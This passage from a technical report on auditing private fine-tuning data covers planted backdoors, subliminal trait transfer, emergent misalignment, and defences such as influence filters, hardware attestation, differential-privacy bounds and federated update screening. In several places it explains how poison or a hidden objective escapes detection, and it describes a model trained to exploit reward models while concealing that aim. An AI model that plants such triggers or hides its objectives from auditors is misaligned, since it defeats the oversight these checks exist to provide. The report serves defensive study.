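By the same arithmetic, reading a random sample is much more likely to turn up planted examples when the dataset is small. Anthropic reports similar vulnerabilities in fine-tuning. If somebody had planted 250 examples among the hospitals' 100,000 notes, a person who read 1,000 notes at random would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, after about two days' work. Hidden data is often a modest fine-tuning set like this one, so an auditor loses more by being unable to sample it than by being unable to sample web text, where random reading finds little anyway.

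Searching a corpus works better than sampling from it when the auditor knows what to look for. Marks and colleagues mixed fictional reports about errors in reward models, the automated graders used in reinforcement learning, into a corpus of 4.5 million texts at a rate of one in 10,000. They then tried semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. When the query described an AI model with concerning behaviours, one of the planted reports ranked 20th. Keyword searches for "AI model" also worked. But when the query was an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with needless chocolate in it, the search usually failed. In the hospital archive, an auditor who already suspected marigolds could quickly find the planted gardening tips by searching for "marigold", but other auditors would be unlikely to try that search.

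### Bad examples with broad effects

A reader can recognise a bad example without foreseeing what it will do to the model. Jan Betley and colleagues gave the first account of emergent misalignment in 2025, reporting that models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. A programmer who reviewed the code would see that it was insecure but would have little reason to expect the model to do anything worse than write more of it. That may not matter if the reviewer deletes the code. Paulo and colleagues point out that harmless versions of such datasets do not cause comparable misalignment. Removing the bad examples should therefore prevent the wider misalignment.

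The removal has to be thorough. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on 5% of their bad-advice data, roughly 300 examples, it became about as misaligned as a model trained on all 5,900. Training on 1% was not enough to have this effect. The training data for these models contained no good advice, so 300 bad letters in an archive of 100,000 would probably do less damage.

### Attribution as a filter

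Data attribution, which traces a behaviour to training examples through influence scores, can also serve as a filter. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the bad career advice had only a modest effect, but the scores ranked examples sensibly across the whole range. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, the highest-scoring tenth led to a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth led to a rate about 20 points below it. Scores worked better on the model that had produced them than on other models, so a hospital that computed scores with a convenient public model would get a weaker filter than if it used the developer's model.

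Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had more success with data that mixed good and bad examples. Ordinary influence scores start from a particular reply, and often pick out training examples that merely share its vocabulary. Kowal and colleagues start from a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and estimate how much each example strengthens it. The simplest version, called a vector filter, scores an example z as

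score(z) = v · a(z),

where v is the direction of the trait and a(z) is the model's activation on the example. It needs no gradients and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for standard influence functions.

They tested the methods on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was faulty. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every case. The full method did best on all four. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics, presumably because wrong sums have little obvious connection to malice.

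Kowal and colleagues also tested a public collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, of which 2–3% was toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its harm score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also gave an instruction score of 67, but a harm score of 0.8. The harm was slight even without filtering, but a hospital archive might contain similar contamination without anyone tampering with it, and a filter that takes little compute removed most of the effect. The filter runs on the model before fine-tuning, so a data owner could use it before any fault appears.

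Attribution fails when no small group of examples is responsible for a behaviour. A related method applies to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It compares how training changed the model's activations with the difference between the two answers in each pair. In its original test, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs eliminated 63% of an unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same method failed against sycophancy that a model had learned from neutral pairs. It probably failed because none of the pairs was itself sycophantic and no small set of them was responsible for most of the effect. Reading the pairs would not have helped either.

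### Text that looks innocent

In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text the teacher wrote, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They had a teacher that favoured owls write sequences of numbers, then filtered out anything that referred to the trait. After training on the numbers, students named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In other runs, students trained on number sequences became broadly misaligned.

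*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary prose instead of numbers. The teacher model paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a language model discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. A second model checked the accepted paraphrases and flagged only about 2%. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and under three for elephants and wolves, and for owls it was not statistically significant. In a further test, the preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points even though the teacher was paraphrasing sentences that insulted dolphins, and anyone who had read that dataset would have predicted a fall.

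The experiment used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student, and nobody checked the full set of paraphrases by hand. A preference for dolphins is also far from a dangerous tendency. Even so, the result limits how much we can expect reading the data to catch, because the reviewers were as strict as anyone could reasonably ask.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest why readers see nothing. They added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared, and the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should have weakened the effect if the text carried the trait through its meaning. The trait seems to pass through accidental quirks in the shared weights, which a human reader cannot see in the text. Software may detect slightly more than a reader can. When a teacher's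 preference came from directly adjusting its activations, Hadley and Gultepe found a trace of the trait in the gradients that the data produced in the starting model, but none in that model's activations.

A saboteur could exploit the same blind spot. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that no data-level defence it tested reliably stopped one such attack, and it recommends also checking provenance and auditing the trained model.

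One recent defence works without reading the text or knowing which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, start from the observation that a teacher's trait should leave much the same mark on everything the teacher writes, whereas the skills that its datasets teach will differ. They fine-tune the same starting model separately on m datasets from one teacher, which gives m changes in the weights, Δ₁ to Δₘ. With Δ̄ as the mean of these changes and S as their covariance matrix, they estimate the direction of the trait as

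û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions along which the datasets' effects differ. Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait and by 3, 6 and 9 along some skill. The mean is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so a plain average would point mostly along the skill. But the variances are 0.02 and 6, and dividing each mean by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

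Egan and colleagues computed the direction from nine datasets and tested it on a tenth. Subtracting the right amount of the direction from the tenth update removed the animal preference and left task performance almost unchanged. A much larger adjustment made the model mention the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so an auditor could discover the trait without guessing it first.

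The method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so somebody has to interpret the result. The tests covered only animal preferences in one model with small adapters, and did not include backdoors. The method is attractive to an auditor because it needs only the updates. If all five hospitals drafted their letters with the same AI writing tool, the developer could try it on their updates from a single round, unless secure aggregation hid them. Egan and colleagues used nine updates rather than five, and notes edited by doctors would carry a fainter signal than text straight from a model, so the method is far from certain to work.

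### What the data adds to an audit of a finished model

The planted reports about reward models were part of the auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the data, and all three found the planted reports, after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth team, which could only question the model, gave up after more than 70 hours, having identified less than 15% of the behaviours that followed from the hidden objective.

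The team that took ten hours best shows what an auditor loses when the data is hidden, because it had the weights but in practice only questioned the model and searched the corpus. It noticed phrases such as "reward model" in the replies and planned to search for them, but found the reports slightly earlier through a coincidence of invented names. Its advantage over the fourth team therefore came mostly from the data. The model could still describe all 52 supposed grading errors when asked about the right fictional study, so the fourth team could have got the whole answer from the model if it had known what to ask. A hospital that cannot share its notes might still share a list of the unusual subjects in them, which would give an auditor some of the same help.

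Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is weak because it compared four teams that differed in skills and size. Their corpus also described the grading errors explicitly, which real training data will seldom do.

Automated auditors can repeat the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals. The agent won 13% of the time, and 42% when an outer process pooled the findings of many agents. Anthropic's summary lists both interpretability tools and semantic search of the data as key to winning but gives no separate success rate for either, so these figures do not show how much the data added.

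### Which poisoning becomes harder to detect

Secrecy reduces the chance of detection most when the planted examples are conspicuous and the resulting behaviour is rare. With the marigold backdoor, for example, somebody reading the notes has a fair chance of finding a gardening tip in a discharge letter, while somebody questioning the finished assistant would have to happen to use the word "marigold". The first probability in the loss is therefore high and the second is close to zero. A small dataset widens the gap, because a few days of reading covers a useful share of it.

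Someone reading the training data would find openly bad advice that has no trigger, but an auditor could also detect its effect by questioning the model, which shows the tendency in ordinary conversations. The models that Paulo and colleagues trained on bad career advice misbehaved so often that nobody would need the training data to notice. Without the data, an auditor of such a model mainly loses the chance to catch the fault before training and to trace it afterwards.

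A few hundred documents in a web-sized corpus are hard to find by reading, even when the data is available. How much harder secrecy makes them to find depends on the filters the developer would otherwise have run, which work better on gibberish than on fluent prose. Subliminal traits and tendencies learned from neutral data are also hard to detect by reading, so a human reader loses almost nothing when that data is hidden. The auditor does lose methods that use the text to compute gradients or activations, but so far those have worked only in some cases.

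Provenance, the record of where each example came from and who or what wrote it, is more useful against such traits than the text. Two faithful paraphrases of a sentence can look equally harmless even when one came from a model with an unwanted tendency, and only the record would reveal the difference. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data. The hospitals could help with both without revealing any notes, by stating which system each batch came from, whether an AI tool drafted the letters and which model the tool was built on. The auditor could then test that tool directly. A tool built on the developer's own starting model would deserve the closest look, since subliminal learning is best established between copies of the same model. But the evidence on transfer between different models is too mixed to treat other tools as safe.

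An employee who plants notes may also be able to falsify the notes' provenance records. Even accurate records would give no reason to suspect the discredited pain protocol, because the hospital's own doctors wrote it.

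## Running checks where the data sits

A program can catch many of the faults that a reader would find in the hospitals' notes, and it can run inside a hospital without showing anybody the text. But the developer then has to trust the result. A hospital could run a weaker program than the one it agreed to, run the right program on a cleaned copy of its archive, or report zero faults without running the program at all. An auditor can rule out most of this by agreeing on the checks, freezing the dataset, running the checks where the data is stored, releasing only limited results, and obtaining evidence that training used the same dataset, in that order.

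### Agreeing the checks and fixing the dataset

For the hospital assistant, the list might include a count of exact duplicates, a search for suppliers' templates, a classifier for unsafe advice, and the vector filter that Kowal and colleagues tested, run on the starting model. For each check, the agreement should specify the exact program, the result that would cause concern, what may leave the hospital, and who investigates an alarm. The parties should set the threshold before anyone sees a result, because a hospital that already knows it has 140 flagged notes may set the limit at 150 to avoid an alarm.

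The hospital then computes a cryptographic hash of its archive and gives the hash to the auditor. The hash does not reveal the notes, but if anyone later changes a single letter, the archive will no longer match it.

Some details of the checks are better left open until the auditor has the hash. A saboteur on the hospital's staff who knew the search terms in advance could word the planted notes to avoid them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this order for auditing finished models, where the auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. With data, the parties can agree on the kind of search in advance and the auditor can supply the queries once the archive is fixed. This is possible even in a system like Google's, where a device approves the programs before it uploads anything, because the programs that Daly and colleagues describe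 can load extra inputs while they run.

### Linking the check to the training run with PAL\*M

A hash alone does not connect a check to a training run. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can make this connection through property attestation. Ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine ran, and property attestation adds a statement about how an operation's inputs relate to its outputs, such as "this model came from fine-tuning that model on this dataset". The statement does not reveal the models or the dataset.

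The scheme has four parties. The prover runs the operation on its own hardware. The initiator requests the operation and collects the evidence. The verifier decides whether to accept the evidence by comparing it with reference values, which a trusted authority supplies. If the hospitals pooled encrypted notes on a machine the developer operates, the developer would be the prover, the hospitals' joint office could be the initiator, and the auditor would be the verifier. Intel and Nvidia would supply reference values for the hardware, and the auditor would already have the hashes of the archives.

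The prover needs an Intel processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer inside a TEE, and an Nvidia H100 GPU in its own protected mode. A request works as follows:

1. The initiator names the operation and its inputs and sends a challenge, a fresh value that stops the prover from passing off old evidence as new.
2. The virtual machine reads the inputs and hashes them.
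3. It runs the operation, using the GPU where necessary, and hashes the outputs.
4. It obtains a signed token from the GPU that identifies the GPU's firmware and settings.
5. It combines the operation, the challenge and the hashes in a report. The processor authenticates the report, and a separate Intel component signs it.

The GPU token matters because the GPU does nearly all the arithmetic in training. If the prover attached an unprotected GPU, the token would be missing and the verifier would reject the evidence.

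Large datasets complicate the second step. They may not fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk that the prover controls, and training reads records from the disk in random order. If the virtual machine hashed everything once at the start, the prover could swap records before training reached them. Hashing each record as training reads it solves that problem but creates another, because an ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records. Two honest runs would give different results. PAL\*M therefore uses an incremental multiset hash, which ignores order:

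MSH(M) = Π h(b)^(M_b).

Here M is the collection of records read during training, h(b) is a number computed from record b, and M_b is the number of times b occurs in M. The multiplication is modulo a large prime, which has 2,048 bits in the prototype.

Suppose three notes have the values 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. The product of the values in any order is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the prover replaces the last note with one whose value is 8, the remainder becomes 10. If the prover drops the last note and repeats the first, the remainder becomes 1. PAL\*M also attaches each record's position in the dataset before hashing it, so the prover cannot answer a request for note 12 with note 40.

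PAL\*M can attest to several kinds of operation:

- For datasets, it covers preprocessing and the distribution of an attribute, such as word length. It can also confirm that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash came from the same data.
- For models, it covers training, fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) and evaluation on a test set.
- For a model in use, it covers single answers and whole chat sessions.

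The auditor of the hospital assistant would chain several of these pieces of evidence. One shows that the agreed check read a dataset with hash H and produced a certain result. Another shows that fine-tuning started from the developer's model, read a dataset with hash H, and produced the assistant. Because both contain H, the assistant learned from the same notes that the program checked. If the training software first splits the notes into pieces, the hashes will differ, and the auditor will also need evidence of that preprocessing. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* describes extending such a chain to the system that serves the model, so that users can trace an answer back to the dataset.

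PAL\*M's own dataset statistics are too simple for a values audit, which would need something like a count of the notes a classifier flags. The design allows for such a count, since measuring a new property requires only an additional script, but Chantasantitam and colleagues did not test one.

The PAL\*M paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, compared with the same protected machine without PAL\*M. Some of its detailed results are slightly higher, with 11.2% for one evaluation and 11.4% for one chat session. Fine-tuning has much less overhead. Training adapters for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 52,000 examples took 262 minutes with PAL\*M and 258 without it.

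Checks on the data can be much slower when the dataset stays on disk, because hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, nearly as long as computing a simple statistic. Computing one statistic over a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. When the same collection was small enough to fit in protected memory, a single hash sufficed and added about four seconds. The hospitals' 100,000 notes would fit easily, so the added time should not deter them.

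PAL\*M's threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks on the hardware, so the auditor must still trust whoever has access to the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave training across several machines to future work. The system therefore suits hospitals that pool encrypted notes better than hospitals that train separately. In federated learning, every hospital would need its own protected hardware. Daly and colleagues mention an Intel system, OpenFL, that works this way. A protected server checks which code ran at each site before it accepts the site's update.

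### Testing the check itself

Attestation proves which check ran, but not that the check was a good one. Suppose a hospital's discharge letters politely recommend the discredited pain protocol, and the hospital checks them with a classifier built to detect abusive language. The signature will be valid and the hashes will match, but the classifier will flag almost none of the letters. That result may even do harm, because people are likely to give it more weight than an unsigned one.

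The auditor can measure how good a check is by adding 50 notes with known faults to a copy of the archive and running the same program on the copy. If the program finds 20 of them, it misses 60% of such notes, and it would miss every note in a group of five about 8% of the time. The copy has a different hash from the real archive, so the auditor can confirm that the test notes never entered training.

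### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed its stated rules without revealing the private data or relying on a chip manufacturer. The prover commits to the data and weights with short fingerprints, expresses the computation as equations, and produces a proof that anyone can check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, find that checking a proof takes little computation and that producing it is the bottleneck.

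*VeriLoRA* (2025) covers every part of a LoRA training step, including the calculation of the weight changes. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which also ties its proofs to the data's provenance, reports 16.8 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. A laptop can check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. The two systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so their figures are not directly comparable.

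If the hospitals trained on 100,000 notes in batches of 16, one pass would take 6,250 steps. At *VeriLoRA*'s rates, one GPU would need between 9 and 18 days to prove them all, or more if each step took longer to prove than those in its tests. The faster system would need 29 to 54 hours. Proving large-scale pre-training is impractical, since Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per training iteration for a modest image classifier.

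Proving that a large language model checked the notes would be slower still. Xia and colleagues list a time of about 13 minutes to run a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens and generate a proof. At that rate, one GPU would need about two and a half years to process 100,000 notes of that length.

To avoid the computation needed to prove each training step, Liang and colleagues instead prove what score a committed model achieves on texts the auditor chose. The proof could help a regulator who cannot see the weights, but it does not establish which data trained the model, despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title.

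| Method | What the evidence covers | Reported cost | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL\*M | Fine-tuning on a dataset with a known hash | 262 minutes instead of 258 for a whole run, 8 billion parameters | Intel's and Nvidia's hardware |
| *VeriLoRA* | Each LoRA step on committed data | 122–249 seconds per step, 3–13 billion parameters | Cryptography |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each LoRA step, tied to data provenance | 17–31 seconds per step | Cryptography |
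| *zkLLMPoT* | A fixed model's score on chosen texts | 41–59 seconds at 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 at 13 billion, for the main operations | Cryptography |

Hardware attestation is currently the practical choice for a model the size of the hospital assistant. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense for short fine-tuning runs when the parties are unwilling to trust a chip manufacturer.

### Letting a language model read the data

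Classifiers and searches find only what somebody thought to look for. The language model that sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is more flexible. According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), it can also answer other questions about a text, such as whether the user is frustrated. The program adds up the answers and releases only the totals, with differentially private noise added (ε = 1 in the published example).

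Cheu and colleagues reset the model after every upload, so one text cannot affect how the model processes the next. Tandon reports batches of up to about 100,000 texts, which is as many notes as the five hospitals have.

An auditor could ask the model whether a letter contains advice unrelated to the patient. This might uncover the planted gardening tips even if nobody had thought to search for "marigold". But a small model would make mistakes, and a saboteur could write notes to mislead it, so the auditor should test it with known faults, as with any other check.

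Google's version, like its training system, lets the operator supply some parts at run time, here the model and its prompt. Outsiders can therefore verify that the totals are private, but not which question produced them. An auditor also needs the evidence to identify the exact question and model, and a system like PAL\*M could include their hashes.

The auditor can also ask only a limited number of questions. If the hospitals allow a total of ε = 1 and the auditor divides it equally among 20 questions, each question gets 0.05, and each answer has 20 times as much noise as it would if the auditor had asked only that question.

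An older idea was to let people inspect imitations of the data. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) used federated learning and differential privacy to train generators on private data, then inspected the output. In one experiment, they simulated a phone keyboard with posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow and introduced a bug that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences. One generator learned only from words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. Without the bug, its most likely outputs included "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug, the top two were "i have" and "i am", and the spaces showed that two words were being treated as one. In another experiment, a bug inverted the handwriting images on half of the simulated phones, and the generated images made this obvious.

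Those faults were widespread. Augenstein and colleagues left open the problem of finding faults that affect only a small part of the data. Privacy protection makes this harder because it keeps the generator from memorising any one person's text.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys later work. Developers can now fine-tune a large language model privately and have it write a synthetic version of a whole dataset, which people can read, filter and label freely. If the hospitals' developer trained the assistant only on synthetic letters, the developer could read all the fine-tuning data. The letters would lose some of the detail in the real notes, and reading them might not reveal a trait that came from the model that wrote them. If the assistant has already learned from the real notes, synthetic letters can show the auditor common patterns but are unlikely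 to show a rare planted example.

### Why private totals hide rare poison

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one contributor, and this includes learning that the contributor poisoned the data. Let D be the dataset without one contributor's poison and D′ the same dataset with it. The auditor sees a summary M and raises an alarm if the result falls in some set S. The false-alarm rate is α = Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the detection rate is β = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the unit of protection is a whole contributor, the definition gives

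β ≤ e^ε α + δ.

With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor detects poison confined to one contributor at most 2.7% of the time, ignoring δ, because the summary hides any single contributor. This limit holds for every possible S, so a better analysis of the same summary cannot exceed it.

The limit weakens when several contributors share the poison. Changing their data one contributor at a time multiplies the factor e^ε at each step, so for k contributors

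β ≤ e^(kε) α + δ (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the same property to calculate how many attackers a federated model's predictions can withstand. The table gives the highest possible detection rate for a false-alarm rate of 1%, again ignoring δ.

| Contributors sharing the poison | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
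| 1 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 55% |
| 5 | 12% | Almost no limit |

These are ceilings, and a check that asks the wrong question will detect nothing however many contributors are involved.

Two features of Google's system also make the auditor's job harder. First, when the model can invent its own categories, the system releases only those with enough support. Tandon's example of an unusual category is "alien encounter". A category called "gardening advice" might never leave the TEE. Second, the system caps how much each contributor can add to a total. Unless the analyst chooses the caps, the system sets them near the 83rd percentile of what contributors supply, so one contributor with an exceptional number of strange texts counts for little more than a busy ordinary one.

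Differential privacy also limits the effect of poisoned data if the model itself was trained with it. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves that an attacker who can change only k items can move such a model only a limited distance towards the attacker's goal. If the guarantee covers each contributor's entire data with ε = 1, one contributor can raise the frequency of an unwanted answer from 0.1% to at most about 0.27%. The worst arrangement is to use differential privacy for the summary of the data but not for training the model, because the poisoned data then has its full effect while the summary conceals it.

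The hospitals cannot realistically use a whole hospital as the unit of privacy in training. Ponomareva and colleagues note that private fine-tuning of large language models typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, and the consortium has only five hospitals. Its privacy guarantee will have to cover patients or single notes instead, which makes it easier to count the notes a hospital has planted. If the unit is a note and ε = 1, the usual noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so 250 planted notes would be easy to detect, provided the check recognised them. The auditor could also ask for a separate total from each hospital. If the unit is a patient, a saboteur could hide all 250 notes in one patient's file, so the hospitals should also limit how many notes per patient enter training.

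A simpler solution is to give the details to someone already allowed to read them. The program can send a list of flagged notes to the hospital's safety officer and a total with random noise added to the developer. The officer can then find a single planted note without anyone outside the hospital seeing it.

### Inspection terms for a licensed corpus

When a contract is the only obstacle to reading the data, as with the medical publisher's case reports, the developer can negotiate for inspection before it signs.

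The cheapest contract term requires the publisher to run the developer's checks and return the results. No one else sees the text, but the publisher has a commercial interest in the checks finding no problems. The contract should therefore identify the exact program by its hash and, where the hardware allows, require attestation that the publisher ran it.

An independent inspector, employed by neither company, can read the reports on the publisher's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Unlike a fixed program, the inspector can investigate something unexpected, such as a series of reports from one clinic that all praise the same implant. The inspector also sees the text without noise and can notice a single odd document. The contract should allow the inspector to describe any serious fault, because the developer could not work out what to repair from a bare "fail".

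The parties can also preserve evidence without anyone reading it at the time. Once the publisher has supplied the archive's hash, the inspector draws a random sample, encrypts it and deposits it with a third party, who releases it only after an agreed event. The sample survives even if the publisher later edits or deletes its files. But if ten reports are bad, a 5% sample has a 40% chance of containing any of them. Depositing an encrypted copy of the whole archive would avoid this problem, if the publisher agrees.

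The right to reopen the data after an incident may be the most valuable contract term, because the auditor will then know what to search for, such as the name of an implant the assistant has started recommending. The contract should define which incidents count, who may then read or search the archive, how soon the publisher must grant access, and how long it must keep the exact version of the data used in training. The developer should keep the starting model and the training settings for the same period, because tracing a behaviour to particular reports may require them.

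The hash shows whether the publisher has produced the same archive. If the publisher has had to delete a report, perhaps because a patient withdrew consent, the hash of the whole archive will no longer match. The publisher should therefore also deposit a hash of each file at the outset, so that the auditor can still verify the remaining files.

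## Screening contributions during federated training

If secure aggregation does not hide the five hospitals' updates, the developer can compare them in each round and shrink, ignore or investigate any that look wrong before they change the shared model. The hospitals do not have to run anything extra on their notes.

### What an update reveals

The size of an update is how far a hospital's notes moved the model, and its direction depends on which weights they moved and which way. The developer cannot read a pain protocol off the numbers in an update, but it can measure how similar two updates are, usually by their cosine similarity,

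cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. A value of 1 means that two hospitals' notes pushed the model in the same direction, and 0 means that the pushes were unrelated. The developer can also add one hospital's adapter to the starting model and see how the result behaves.

Early updates are the most useful for detecting a backdoor. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) measured the strength of a backdoor's signal in the combined update in each round. The signal grew quickly, peaked and then faded, because a model that already has the backdoor learns little more from the poisoned examples. Once it fades, updates from affected contributors look much like anyone else's.

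A backdoor planted during federated training may not affect the honest participants' models noticeably until many rounds later. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) trained 16 copies of a model whose owners exchanged adapters directly, without a central server. One hostile owner taught its copy to refuse any request that contained a trigger. For about twelve rounds, the honest owners' models behaved almost as they would have without the attack. Refusals then rose, and the worst-affected honest model eventually refused up to 78% of triggered requests. A developer that deletes the early updates could therefore lose its best evidence of the attack before anybody notices a problem.

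### Limiting the size of an update

The simplest defence is clipping. The developer picks a maximum length C and shortens any longer update to fit:

u → u · min(1, C / ‖u‖).

If the server limits the size of each update to C and gives n contributors equal weight, one contributor can move the average by at most C/n per round. This prevents a saboteur from taking over the model with one enormous update, but small pushes add up. With five hospitals and C = 1, a saboteur who always pushes the same way could move the model by up to 0.2 per round, or 20 over 100 rounds.

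The developer can also add random noise to the average, but a steady push can outgrow the noise, which partly cancels itself over time. Suppose that each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the saboteur's chosen direction, that the saboteur contributes 0.2 in that direction, and that the honest hospitals' training does not undo any of the push. After 25 rounds, the push totals 5 and the accumulated noise is typically about 5 as well. After 100 rounds, the push totals 20 and the noise is typically only about 10. More noise would mask the push for longer, but it would equally mask a treatment that only one hospital knows about. With only five hospitals, adding enough noise for a differential privacy guarantee that covers a whole hospital remains unrealistic.

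Clipping does little against hostile updates of ordinary size. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in which the hostile contributors enlarged their updates by only a fifth. It compared plain averaging with FLAME, an older defence that combines clustering, clipping and noise. For backdoors meant to make a Llama model speak negatively about a topic, the trigger worked 44–92% of the time with plain averaging, depending on the attack, and 49–88% with FLAME.

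### Medians and trimmed means

The developer can use an average that extreme values hardly affect, rather than limiting an extreme update. Suppose four honest hospitals send 2, 3, 3 and 4 for one weight, and a saboteur sends 48.

| Rule | Treatment of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 48 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds them and divides by five | 12 |
| Mean after clipping at 5 | Counts 48 as 5 | 3.4 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the lowest and highest, averages the rest | 3.3 |
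| Median | Takes the middle value | 3 |

The honest hospitals' average is 3. If the saboteur sent 4,800 instead, the mean would rise to 962 and the other three results would stay the same. A coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean repeats this calculation for every weight. The median resists sabotage as long as fewer than half the hospitals are hostile, but with three saboteurs out of five, the middle value would be one of theirs.

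Krum, another rule of this kind, compares whole updates. It selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and a variant called Multi-Krum averages several such updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) groups all these rules as robust aggregation and distinguishes them from filtering, which tries to identify suspicious contributors and exclude them. Attackers can tailor updates to pass either defence, according to the same paper.

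### Filtering out contributors that agree too much

Chen and colleagues found that when several contributors were working on the same backdoor, their updates resembled one another unusually closely, rather than being outliers as one would expect. These contributors share a goal, whereas honest contributors have different data and so change the model in different ways.

The FedGraph method treats contributors as points in a network and links any two whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then measures how many links each contributor has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how near it is to all the others. A clustering algorithm looks for a group containing more than half of the contributors, and the developer ignores contributors outside that group for the round.

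The tests used ten contributors, up to four of them hostile, and three language models of about seven billion parameters. FedGraph caught 95.5% of hostile contributors on average and wrongly excluded 2.33% of honest ones. The negative-sentiment backdoor almost disappeared. According to the paper's abstract, attack success rates were consistently below 10%, but the detailed results include rates of 21% for one jailbreak attack and 18% for one that caused refusals.

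Agreement between contributions is a less useful clue for the hospitals, because a lone saboteur has no accomplice whose contributions would match, and two honest hospitals that bought the same letter-writing software might agree very closely.

### Catching harmful answers without a trigger

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied contributors whose data contained harmful answers. There were ten contributors with 500 examples each, and between two and five of them were hostile. The honest contributors used real conversations with chatbots, from the LMSYS-Chat or WildChat datasets. The hostile ones used harmful question-and-answer pairs, which came from the BeaverTails dataset or were generated by a model.

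When all contributors were honest, a safety classifier rated 76% of a Llama model's answers to harmful requests as safe. The figure fell to 21% with two hostile contributors and 15% with three. The older defences barely helped against three. Multi-Krum raised the figure to 21% and FLAME raised it to 18%, but the trimmed mean made things worse, lowering it to 11%.

Safe-FedLLM uses a classifier on the updates themselves. Before federated training begins, the developer simulates it with known harmless and harmful data and collects the resulting updates. It then trains a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart:

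s = σ(a · x + c),

where x contains the changes to the adapter's B matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to length 1, a and c are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. During the real training, the developer gives less weight to contributors with high scores.

The first of three versions scores every local training step, and the second scores each contributor's final update. Both become less accurate as the shared model drifts from the one the probe was trained on, so the developer holds each contributor's weight constant after 20 rounds. In the third version, each contributor also trains a separate "shadow" adapter, which is used only for the probe's scoring and never enters the shared model. The table gives the range of results for the Llama model across all four dataset combinations and all shares of hostile contributors.

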